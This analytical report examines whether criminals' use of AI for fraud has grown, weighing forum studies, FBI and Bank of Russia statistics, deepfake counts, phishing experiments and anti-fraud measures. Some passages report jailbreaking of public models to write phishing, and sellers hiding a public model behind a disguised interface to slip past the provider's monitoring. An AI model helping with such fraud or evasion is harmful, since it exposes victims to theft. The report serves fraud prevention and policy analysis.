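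Their reply is convincing for products that need customers. If thousands of people were paying for dark models that worked, some would post reviews, compare them or ask for help. The reply is much weaker for a fraudster who asks an ordinary chatbot to translate a letter, because he needs no advice and has nothing to sell. The silence on the forums is therefore better evidence about ready-made services than about AI in fraud generally. Flashpoint's explanation also fits poorly with the growth in advertisements that RED Security found, because sellers on forums should lose customers if criminals can manage alone. Both could be true if experienced criminals are leaving the market while beginners enter it.

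Language could explain part of the difference in growth. Dread is an English-language forum, and the Cambridge study used English keywords, so Russian threads would match mainly when they used a product's name or an English abbreviation. As a Russian company, RED Security probably covers Russian-language forums more thoroughly. Resold AI might also grow faster on those forums for a practical reason. Radware notes that restrictions on Russian payment providers can make it difficult to pay for Western AI services, which gives local sellers something to offer even when the product is only a wrapper.

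There is less reason to think that Russian-speaking criminals get more out of these products. Several of ReliaQuest's examples come from Russian-language forums. On one, a member said that an AI capable of real hacking would make too many mistakes and cost more than most criminals could afford. On another, a member advised someone looking for jailbreak prompts to use an uncensored model instead. BI.ZONE, which is also Russian, found that 77% of the posts it examined were about jailbreaking public models, so ready-made products were not the main topic there either.

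Timing matters too, because most of the studies barely overlap with RED Security's second sample, which runs from October 2025 to October 2026.

| Study | What it examined | Period | Overlap with RED Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | mentions of malicious AI tools | 2024 | none |
| Resecurity | mentions and "use" of such tools | 2024–2025 | up to 3 months |
| Group-IB | threads with AI in the title | 2019–2025 | up to 3 months |
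| Radware | forum visitors who used AI | January 2026 | 1 month |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | AI mentions on Dread | February 2018 – January 2026 | about 4 months |
| Hughes and colleagues, original sample | forum discussions | November 2022 – December 2025 | about 2 months |
| Hughes and colleagues, extended sample | forum discussions | November 2022 – July 2026 | about 9 months |

A rise that began in 2026 would not appear in most of these studies. The important exception is the extended Cambridge sample, which covers about nine months of RED Security's period and also shows AI-related services becoming more common. Many more forum members in that sample were using AI, but they mainly used Claude and other mainstream products, and the benefits went to people who already had the skills. None of the samples covers August, September or October 2026, so a late surge in the use of ready-made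 services would not appear in any of them.

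## Has fraud that uses AI increased?

Fraud that uses AI has probably increased, but neither the FBI nor the Russian authorities have published figures for two comparable years, so the size of the increase is unknown. In 2025, the FBI began counting complaints that mention AI. Russian officials have published a count of deepfake victims for the first five months of 2026. RED Security says advertisements for ready-made AI services tripled in a year when total thefts from Russian bank customers barely changed.

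### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893,346,472. These were 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses:

$893 million ÷ $20,877 million ≈ 4.3%

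A complaint gets the label if it contains a reference to artificial intelligence. Nobody has to find the tool or confirm that the fraudster used one. Sundriyal and colleagues therefore overstate what the figure measures when they cite it as complaints about "AI-enabled fraud".

The label can include fraud that didn't use AI and miss fraud that did. People who lose money to a fake "AI trading robot" will probably mention AI, even if the fraudster wrote every message by hand. But someone who spends months chatting with an invented investor won't mention it if they never suspect that a language model wrote the replies.

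| Type of fraud | All losses | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
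| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Some of that may come from fake investments in AI, which is a fashionable investment. The hypothetical fraud against the accountant would count as business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into transferring money. Only 1% of the losses in that category were AI-related. Victims also reported losing over $5 million to "distress" scams, which can use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble.

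These shares may be somewhat low. The FBI gives every complaint one crime type, but the AI-related complaints in its breakdown add up to only 13,496. The breakdown leaves out the other 8,868, along with about $95 million in losses.

The FBI points out that AI-related investment losses were $632 million out of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap could also mean that most investment fraudsters don't use AI. The age figures are also ambiguous. AI came up in 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. Older people may encounter AI less often, or they may be less likely to recognise it.

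The FBI's report can't show a trend because the FBI did not capture the AI label in 2023 or 2024, as it notes in a three-year comparison of complaints from people over 60. Total losses can't settle the question either, because AI-related losses could have tripled without standing out in the total. Losses from all complaints rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. If AI-related losses had tripled to $893 million, they would have accounted for about $596 million, or 14%, of that increase.

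### Thefts from Russian bank customers

Criminals stole ₽29.3 billion from bank customers in Russia in 2025, 6.4% more than in 2024, according to the Bank of Russia's *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026). The number of thefts rose by 31.2%. These figures cover both transfers that criminals made from customers' accounts and transfers that they tricked customers into making.

The Bank of Russia's *Review of Authorised Frauds* attributes much of this difference to a new reporting function. From October 2025, large banks had to let customers report thefts through their mobile apps, and some banks introduced the function early. Many of the customers who used it had lost small amounts and had never reported a theft before. The average theft fell from ₽22,900 to ₽18,600, although the central bank attributes that fall to better anti-fraud systems.

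The table combines the Bank of Russia's *Banks prevent theft of ₽3.5 trillion in 2025 Q3* (2025) and *Countering fraudulent transfers* (2026) with the bank's statistics for the two quarters in between. The latest figures come from the news site Lenta.ru.

| Quarter | Thefts | Money stolen | Attempted thefts that banks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 460,100 | ₽8.2 billion | ₽3.5 trillion |
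| October–December 2025 | 541,163 | ₽7.94 billion | ₽2.35 trillion |
| January–March 2026 | 495,761 | ₽7.40 billion | ₽1.81 trillion |
| April–June 2026 | 458,700 | just under ₽7.4 billion | almost ₽1.9 trillion |
| July–September 2026 | 477,400 | just over ₽7.2 billion | about ₽2.2 trillion |

In the third quarter of 2026, the number of thefts was 4% higher than a year earlier, but the amount stolen was 12% lower. Kalinina (2026), in *Мошенники похитили у россиян 7,2 млрд руб. за квартал* ("Fraudsters Stole 7.2 Billion Roubles from Russians in a Quarter"), reports that the amount fell 1.4% from the second quarter. But the third quarter of 2025 was unusually bad. Subtracting the last quarter of 2025 from the annual total leaves about ₽21.4 billion for the first nine months, compared with about ₽22 billion for the same months of 2026. The amount stolen over nine months therefore rose by about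 3%, far less than the tripling in advertisements.

The value of blocked attempts fell by more than a third between the two third quarters. If cheap AI services had greatly increased the number of frauds that reach the payment stage, blocked attempts would probably have risen. But blocked attempts also depend on the banks' rules, and a bank never sees a fraudulent message that the recipient ignores.

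One kind of fraud can grow even when the total is flat. Companies' share of the stolen money rose from 7.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 11.3% in the second, so their losses grew by more than 40%, to about ₽830 million. The Bank of Russia's *Antifraud measures* (2026) describes many first-quarter attacks on companies that used emails to trick employees into downloading malicious files. A language model could have written those emails, but the bank's annual review has no category for AI.

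The number of cybercrimes recorded by police fell by almost a third in the first eight months of 2026, Lenta.ru reports. Vesti, citing the Interior Ministry, reports that crimes committed through social networks and messaging apps fell by 58% in the first half of the year, to 98,000. Russia began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, which may explain part of the drop. The use of AI could still have grown while the total fell.

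### Deepfake victims in Russia

The closest thing to an official Russian count of AI crime is a count of deepfake victims. In June 2026 Danil Filippov, deputy head of the Interior Ministry's investigations department, said fraudsters had used deepfakes to deceive 4,000 people since the start of the year. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that he called deepfakes the most dangerous tool fraudsters have, but said imitations of a victim's relatives were not yet very widespread. He gave no figure for an earlier period, so his count doesn't show whether the number has risen. In roughly the same five months, banks recorded about 800,000 thefts, 200 times as many.

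The reported losses differ by a factor of ten. Vesti's report of Filippov's speech puts them at ₽21 billion. A week later, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva, Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of the management board at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said there were at least as many victims in the same period but put their losses at just over ₽2 billion. The larger figure is more than the roughly ₽12 billion that banks recorded for all thefts in those months. The police may include losses that banks don't, such as cash that victims hand to a courier, but a misplaced decimal point seems more likely, since ₽2.1 billion would match Kuznetsov's figure.

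Govorit Moskva also reports an average loss of up to ₽16 million per attack. Across 4,000 victims, that would total ₽64 billion, so the average must apply to a much smaller group, perhaps companies.

Counts of deepfakes have grown quickly. Vedomosti's *Количество дипфейков в России выросло в 26 раз с начала 2025 года* (2026) ("Number of Deepfakes in Russia Rises 26-Fold since Start of 2025") attributes the 26-fold figure to Kuznetsov. Govorit Moskva describes it as growth in the amount of deepfake material online, which could include jokes and political videos as well as fraud.

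VisionLabs, a Russian company that makes facial recognition software, counts unique deepfakes instead. According to Vesti, it found 84 in 2024, 627 in 2025 and about 900 by September 2026. If the 900 were all found in 2026, the annual rate had roughly doubled since 2025. If the figures are running totals, about 270 were new in 2026 and growth had slowed. VisionLabs' director says criminals use each deepfake repeatedly, in tens of thousands of attacks a year, so the number of attacks could grow without any new deepfakes.

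### Why it is hard to tell whether a fraud used AI

Victims see only a small part of a fraud. The accountant in the invented example would discover that the voice was fake when she spoke to her real director, but she could not know that a language model had picked her out of a stolen database and drafted the first email. The finance worker in Hong Kong could likewise check with his real colleagues, but someone who falls in love with an invented stranger has no real person to check with. Known cases of AI fraud therefore probably overrepresent imitations of people the victim knows and underrepresent frauds in which AI only wrote or translated the text.

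The people who record a fraud may have no reason to ask about AI. A bank needs to know where the money went, and the Bank of Russia sorts thefts by payment method, such as cards, accounts and electronic wallets. Fraud specialists often sort frauds by the story used to deceive the victim. For example, CNews' *Bi.Zone AntiFraud* (2026), on fraud schemes in the third quarter of 2026, leads with a sevenfold rise in the use of esoteric services to deceive people. A chatbot could pose as a fortune-teller, but this kind of count would record only that the fraud involved fortune-telling.

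Once an authority starts asking about AI, the number of AI cases it records can rise even if fraudsters don't use AI more often. Suppose that fraudsters use AI against 100,000 people every year, and that 20,000 of those people file a complaint. If 10% of the complaints mention AI in the first year, the authority records 2,000 cases. If publicity about deepfakes raises the share to 30% the next year, the count triples to 6,000. The new reporting function in Russian banking apps similarly raised the number of recorded thefts. The FBI's AI count for 2026 could also rise simply because more people have learned to suspect AI.

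### Experiments on people

Researchers who run their own experiments know which messages AI wrote. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen tested whether six leading AI models would help with phishing, then sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked on a link in the emails. With so few participants, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

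A real fraudster would still have to get a password or a payment from a victim who clicked, so clicks don't measure losses. The emails also came from mainstream models rather than products sold on shadow forums. The experiment shows that AI-written fraud can work on people, but also that a fraudster may not need a ready-made AI service to attempt it.

An earlier experiment by Heiding and other colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), compared phishing emails by AI with those by human experts. The 101 participants were divided into four groups. In the group that received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked on the link. In the group that received emails by human experts, 54% clicked. The rate was the same for emails from an AI system that had researched each person online and written to them without help. When a person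 checked and improved the AI's work, 56% clicked.

The AI matched the experts, so its main advantage was saving their time, which fits the earlier argument about the cost of each attempt. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The AI emails that did worse than older phishing in Lin and colleagues' test were not personalised.

### Evidence that would connect a product to a victim

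Investigators could start with sales records from a seized service. Sundriyal and colleagues cite Genesis Market, which had sold about 1.5 million stolen digital identities before police seized it in 2023. Each identity belongs to a real person, so investigators can compare such a list with reports from banks. A dark model's customer list is less useful because it includes buyers but not their victims. Customers' saved requests would be more useful. If a customer had asked for a letter to a particular accountant two days before she lost money, the police would have a strong link between the product and the fraud.

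Payments can show that a product had buyers, as the 84 payments to the original WormGPT's addresses did. To link such payments to losses, investigators would have to trace them to the buyers' wallets and check whether victims' money had also passed through those wallets. Money mules and cash withdrawals can break that trail.

Police can also recover the tool itself. If investigators obtained the records of the call centre software that Group-IB uncovered, they could match the calls to victims' complaints to find out which frauds used AI and how much each victim lost.

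They still wouldn't know how much of that money the criminals would have stolen without AI. To find out, they would need to compare a gang's number of victims before and after it bought the service, and do the same for similar gangs that didn't buy it. If the buyer went from 20 victims a month to 30 while the others stayed at 20, the service probably helped. If the others also rose to 30, something else, such as a large new data leak, was probably responsible.

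To measure the trend, police could take a random sample of solved fraud cases each year and check the seized devices for AI tools the same way each time. Finding them in 20 of 1,000 cases one year and 60 of 1,000 the next would be good evidence that their use had tripled among the fraudsters police catch. The sample would have to be random because detectives are more likely to remember and report a case with a deepfake than one with an ordinary letter written by a chatbot.

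## What can be done about the sellers and their tools?

Police, AI companies, banks, lawmakers and potential victims can each interrupt the trade at a different point. Protecting payments and bank accounts is the most promising approach, because a fraudster needs those whichever AI product he uses. Closing forums and banning accounts also helps, but closures tend to have only short-term effects, and a ban doesn't stop a seller from running a model on his own computer.

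### Sellers and forums

Life.ru reports that Anton Dyakov, deputy head of an information security firm, responded to RED Security's figures by calling for more active efforts to find criminal services and block their finances. In practice, police would have to find and close the services, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges would have to cut off their income.

When police seize a forum, sellers lose their advertisements and the reputations they have built, and buyers have to decide again whom to trust. But another forum can soon take its place. Sundriyal and colleagues cite RaidForums, which police took down in 2022 and BreachForums quickly replaced. In January 2025, police from eight countries seized Cracked, where members could get AI-based tools for finding security flaws, according to the EU's police agency, Europol. A year later the forum was running again, and Radware was studying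 its visitors.

The best measurements of what seizures achieve come from the trade in "booter" services, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Like many AI services for fraudsters, booters are cheap subscriptions for people with little skill, but researchers can count the attacks without relying on advertisements. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) found in *Booting the Booters* that an FBI operation in December 2018, which combined seizures with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Attacks also fell worldwide for 13 weeks when one large forum closed its section for booters, but well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

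*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger operation that began in December 2022. Over half the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. They had 80–90% fewer visitors than before, and attacks fell by 20–40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most. A second wave of seizures achieved little.

A seller of AI services could probably return just as fast, since he needs only a new address, a payment page and the same model. His customers may take longer to find him, but he could attract new ones by adopting a famous name such as WormGPT. A successful seizure could even raise RED Security's figure, because sellers repost their advertisements.

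Sundriyal and colleagues propose targeting the forum's structure. A small group of members active in several stages of fraud writes almost half the content, and arresting some of them might do more damage than closing a site. But the people who write most may be teachers and gossips rather than important suppliers, so police would need to know what each of them does.

### Cutting off the money

The case for blocking payments is strong in older online trades. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the medicines, fake luxury goods and software. A seller can replace a website in an hour, but finding a new bank to process card payments takes much longer.

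Sellers of dark models usually avoid this weakness by taking cryptocurrency. The Bank of Russia's *Artificial intelligence, cryptocurrencies, and online fraud* (2026) describes how organisers of pyramid schemes also use it to stay anonymous and avoid prosecution. The central bank found more than 7,000 pyramids and other fraud schemes in 2025, and organisers had copied some of them over 300 times. If AI services are blocked one by one, sellers will probably copy them too.

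Cryptocurrency leaves a public record, and sellers usually have to use an exchange to convert it to ordinary money. The original WormGPT received its 84 known payments at two addresses, so exchanges could have watched for money from those two. A more careful seller gives every customer a new address or uses services that mix his money with other people's. He can also open an exchange account in another person's name, using deepfakes sold on his forum for that purpose.

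### What AI companies can do

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use them and ban accounts that break the rules. Their own reports show that they catch some sellers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a person who used its Claude model to develop ransomware and sold it on forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller depended on Claude for the difficult parts. A mainstream model therefore gave this beginner more help than BI.ZONE got from dark models. Anthropic banned the account and warned its partners.

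The same report describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI tools for romance scams. The bot advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence. It resembled what RED Security calls a ready-made service, and it depended on Anthropic, which had never agreed to take part.

When a seller puts a disguised interface in front of a public model, every customer's request passes through the model provider's computers. The provider may see thousands of requests that begin with the same hidden instruction, or one account that writes love letters in several languages all day. If it closes the account, all the seller's customers lose access at once. The seller can resume with a new or stolen account, or with another company's model, but the interruption costs the seller money and may drive customers away.

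A lawsuit can go further than a ban. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the group's operation. According to *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, which Microsoft published in February 2025, members began blaming one another after the seizure. Microsoft then named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Few AI companies will want to go to court over every Telegram bot.

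None of these measures works on an open-weight model that a seller has altered and runs himself, because the developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to close. Most of the uncensored models in BI.ZONE's study were of this kind. Websites that host models can delete altered versions, and companies that rent out servers can close a seller's account, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can run it elsewhere.

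Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that an altered version lacks it too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports some success with this for knowledge about biological weapons. This method would hardly help against fraud, because any model that can write business letters can also write fraudulent ones.

Safeguards on public models are still worthwhile, since the Cambridge research found that they slow ordinary forum members down and push them towards weaker models. But a model that refused every request about fraud would also harm potential victims. OpenAI estimated in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them.

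### Identity checks and transfers

Banks and exchanges can make deepfakes less useful by checking more than the face. They can ask an applicant to move in an unexpected way, look for traces of synthetic video, and test whether the picture comes from a real camera or from a program imitating one. But such detectors go out of date quickly. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes shared online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 45–50% lower than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human specialists.

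An institution can limit the number of attempts per device without having to recognise deepfakes. In the case Group-IB investigated, 88 devices may have made all 8,065 attempts to pass one institution's check. If 1% of attempts succeeded, about 81 would have got through. A limit of three attempts per device would have allowed only 264 attempts, of which about three would have succeeded at the same rate. To make as many attempts as before, the fraudsters would have needed almost 2,700 devices, or software that makes one device look like many.

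An honest applicant with a poor camera could also use up the three attempts and have to visit a branch. Someone who is housebound or lives far from a branch might give up. Storing more faces and voices also creates a new target for thieves, and a customer can't change a stolen face as they would a password. In Kommersant, Natalya Kasperskaya, a co-founder of the security company Kaspersky Lab, listed data leaks among the risks of using biometrics and AI in banking.

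Even a perfect identity check won't stop a fraud in which the customer makes the payment herself, but the bank can still delay the transfer. Under a Russian law in force since July 2024, banks must hold a transfer for two days if the recipient's details are in the central bank's database of fraud cases. A bank that sends the money anyway has to repay the customer. In the invented fraud, the accountant would probably see her real director within those two days.

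Results since then have been mixed. Banks stopped 72.17 million attempted thefts in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023, according to the magazine Bankovskoye Obozreniye, which credits the new rules with an improvement. But the Bank of Russia recorded a 74% rise in the amount stolen that year. The increase slowed to 6.4% in 2025, the first full year under the law. The law may have contributed to the slowdown, though Russia also began restricting calls on messaging apps that August. Fraudsters can get around the database by using new accounts or persuading victims to hand cash to a courier.

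Banks also delay transfers that look unusual, and this mostly affects honest customers. Suppose that 100 of every million transfers are fraudulent and that a bank's software catches 90 of them. If it also stops 1% of honest transfers, it holds up almost 10,000 of those, or about 111 for every fraud it catches. If the bank cuts its false alarms to 0.1%, it holds up about 11 for every fraud. With so many false alarms, a delay is easier to justify than a refusal, but it can still be serious for someone who is paying for an operation or buying a flat.

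### Russia's anti-fraud laws

Russia has responded to fraud with three packages of legislation, most of which would apply whether or not a fraudster used AI. The first had about 30 measures when it passed its first reading in March 2025, according to Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry drafting new measures to fight fraud, incl. droppers, deepfakes* (2025). One measure bans bank and government employees from using foreign messaging apps to contact clients. If employees obey the ban, customers can dismiss anyone on WhatsApp who claims to work for their bank, however convincing the voice messages are.

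The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, has also adopted the second package, Antifraud 2.0, which the Bank of Russia (2026) explained in June. From 2027, banks will have to reimburse customers when criminals use malicious software to steal their money through a banking app. With the customer's permission, the bank should check the device for such software and reject the transaction if it finds any. These measures wouldn't help the accountant, who makes the payment herself on a clean device.

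Telecom operators will have to detect fraudulent calls and share financial liability with the banks. After a theft, whichever company failed to follow the anti-fraud rules must cover the loss. This approach is promising because it gives companies a reason to stop more fraud without anyone having to prove that AI was involved. If both companies followed the rules, however, the victim presumably bears the loss.

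The package also limits each person to 20 payment cards across all banks. A gang that wants 1,000 cards would need them in at least 50 people's names. It could recruit money mules or open accounts in people's names without their knowledge, so the limit may increase demand for deepfakes that pass identity checks.

People in the fraud database lose some access to remote banking. The Bank of Russia says that under the new law, a first listing will last one year and any later listing three years. People can challenge a listing, and police can have it removed early by reporting that the case is closed. These limits matter to people whom a bank has listed by mistake.

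The Digital Development Ministry published the third package for discussion on 30 September. Vesti reports that it would create a database of people who hand fraudsters their phone numbers or online accounts. According to the publisher Open Systems, it would also tighten the rules for selling SIM cards and require virtual telephone exchanges, which scam call centres can use, to connect through registered Russian network addresses. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has said the bill may reach the Duma this year, the magazine Profil reports, but the ministry expects it to take effect only in March 2028. By then, downloadable models may well be as capable as today's best closed ones.

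### Should using AI mean a longer sentence?

Russian officials have also proposed harsher punishment for criminals who use AI. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin ordered a study of the idea, and several competing versions appeared in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who proposed it | What it would cover | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | LDPR party deputies and two senators | deepfakes used in any crime | aggravating circumstance |
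| 28 July | Investigative Committee | information technology, including AI, used in any crime | aggravating circumstance |
| 24 September | Interior Ministry, with the Justice Ministry | AI used in defamation, unlawful access to data, malware and some other offences | qualifying feature |
| 25 November | Yekaterina Torkunova, law professor | crimes committed with AI | separate offence |

An aggravating circumstance lets a judge choose a harsher sentence within the range the law already sets, while a qualifying feature moves the crime into a more serious category with its own range. Vedomosti also reported on 12 August that a bill on AI and deepfakes had reached the Duma. Lawyers were still debating the basic form of the rule in late November, as shown by Torkunova's proposal, which the legal news agency RAPSI reported the day after RED Security's figures appeared.

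The government and the Supreme Court both raised objections to the deepfake bill, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The government said that other Russian laws don't yet regulate deepfakes, so courts might apply the term wrongly. The Supreme Court pointed to the small number of criminal cases involving AI and preferred to add deepfakes to particular offences, such as fraud. Fraud was not among the three offences named in RB.ru's report on the Interior Ministry's version of the bill.

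Valery Sidorenko, a member of the Digital Development Ministry's public council, opposes a general rule that would punish fraud more severely when it involves AI. Fraud is already illegal, and he told the television channel Zvezda that AI is only a tool. Courts don't give fraudsters harsher sentences for using a telephone or Photoshop, so he sees no reason to do so for a chatbot. He would rather focus on pursuing organised groups and informing the public.

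Alexander Bastrykin, who heads the Investigative Committee, argues that digital tools can greatly multiply the harm from a crime. According to SecurityLab, his version of the proposed aggravating circumstance would apply when technology was the main means of committing the crime or made the damage many times greater. Courts would have to consider the technology's role in the crime, so merely owning a smartphone wouldn't count. He also argues that a general rule would last longer than detailed additions to individual offences, which new technology can quickly make outdated. Russian law already treats using a VPN or proxy server to reach blocked sites as an aggravating circumstance.

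Bastrykin's reply is strongest when a fraudster uses AI to approach thousands of people, most of whom never pay, because a sentence based on the money stolen may not reflect how many people were targeted. The reply is weaker for a single successful fraud, since the victim loses the same amount whether a person or a model wrote the letter.

Italy has adopted a rule much like Bastrykin's. Since October 2025, its courts can increase a sentence by up to a third if the criminal used AI in an insidious way, or if AI made it harder for people to defend themselves or made the consequences worse. The same law made it an offence to harm someone by spreading deepfakes of them without consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. The sentencing rule does not punish every use of AI, but prosecutors have to prove what the AI contributed.

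That proof will often be hard to find. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, parliament's newspaper, Senator Artyom Sheikin supports the Russian idea in principle but told the news outlet SenatInform that the law must specify how investigators would confirm that AI was used and how its use was linked to the crime. Group-IB warns that AI-enabled attacks leave little forensic trace. Investigators may have a recording of a deepfake, but a letter written by a chatbot looks like any other letter.

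Longer sentences also deter only people who expect to be caught. The lawyer Andrei Knyazev told Vesti that the rule would probably help, but that specialised police units would help more and that many offenders are abroad. The general rules also do not deal directly with sellers, who may rent out a dark model without taking part in any particular fraud. Sidorenko accepts that the state may eventually need to restrict models that hackers have altered for crime. Such a law would cover the sellers, but it would have to allow for security researchers who use the same models legally.

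### Checks that don't depend on the voice or face

People can't rely on spotting a fake. In 2025, MWS AI, which like RED Security belongs to the MTS group, showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them generated by AI. Bankovskoye Obozreniye reported that more than 60% failed to tell the fakes from the real pictures, and that 81% accepted one of the fakes as genuine. People will probably do no better when they are frightened and on a bad telephone line.

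Training people to be more alert has also had disappointing results. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months. Employees who had received training failed the tests only 1.7% less often than those who hadn't. This is a reason to doubt that the public information Sidorenko recommends would achieve much if it only tells people to watch out.

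Calling back on a known number works no matter how good the imitation is. The accountant in the invented fraud asked the director to call her, which let the fraudsters place the call. If she had hung up and dialled the number already in her phone, she would have reached the real director. She shouldn't use a number from the suspicious message or reply in the same chat, because the fraudsters may control both. Calling back can still fail if they have taken over the director's phone number, so a large payment should also need approval from a second employee.

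Asking a question that only the real person can answer is another useful check. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The answer must not be in a leaked database or on social media, which rules out birthdays, pets and employers. Families can also agree on a code word, as long as they never send it in a message a thief could read.

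Fraudsters try to stop victims from verifying the request. They say that the director's phone is broken, that the deal is secret or that a relative will go to prison unless the money arrives within an hour. A company can protect its employees by requiring them to call back before making any large or unusual payment, whoever asks for it. An accountant then doesn't have to decide whether the voice sounds right or risk offending her boss by doubting him.
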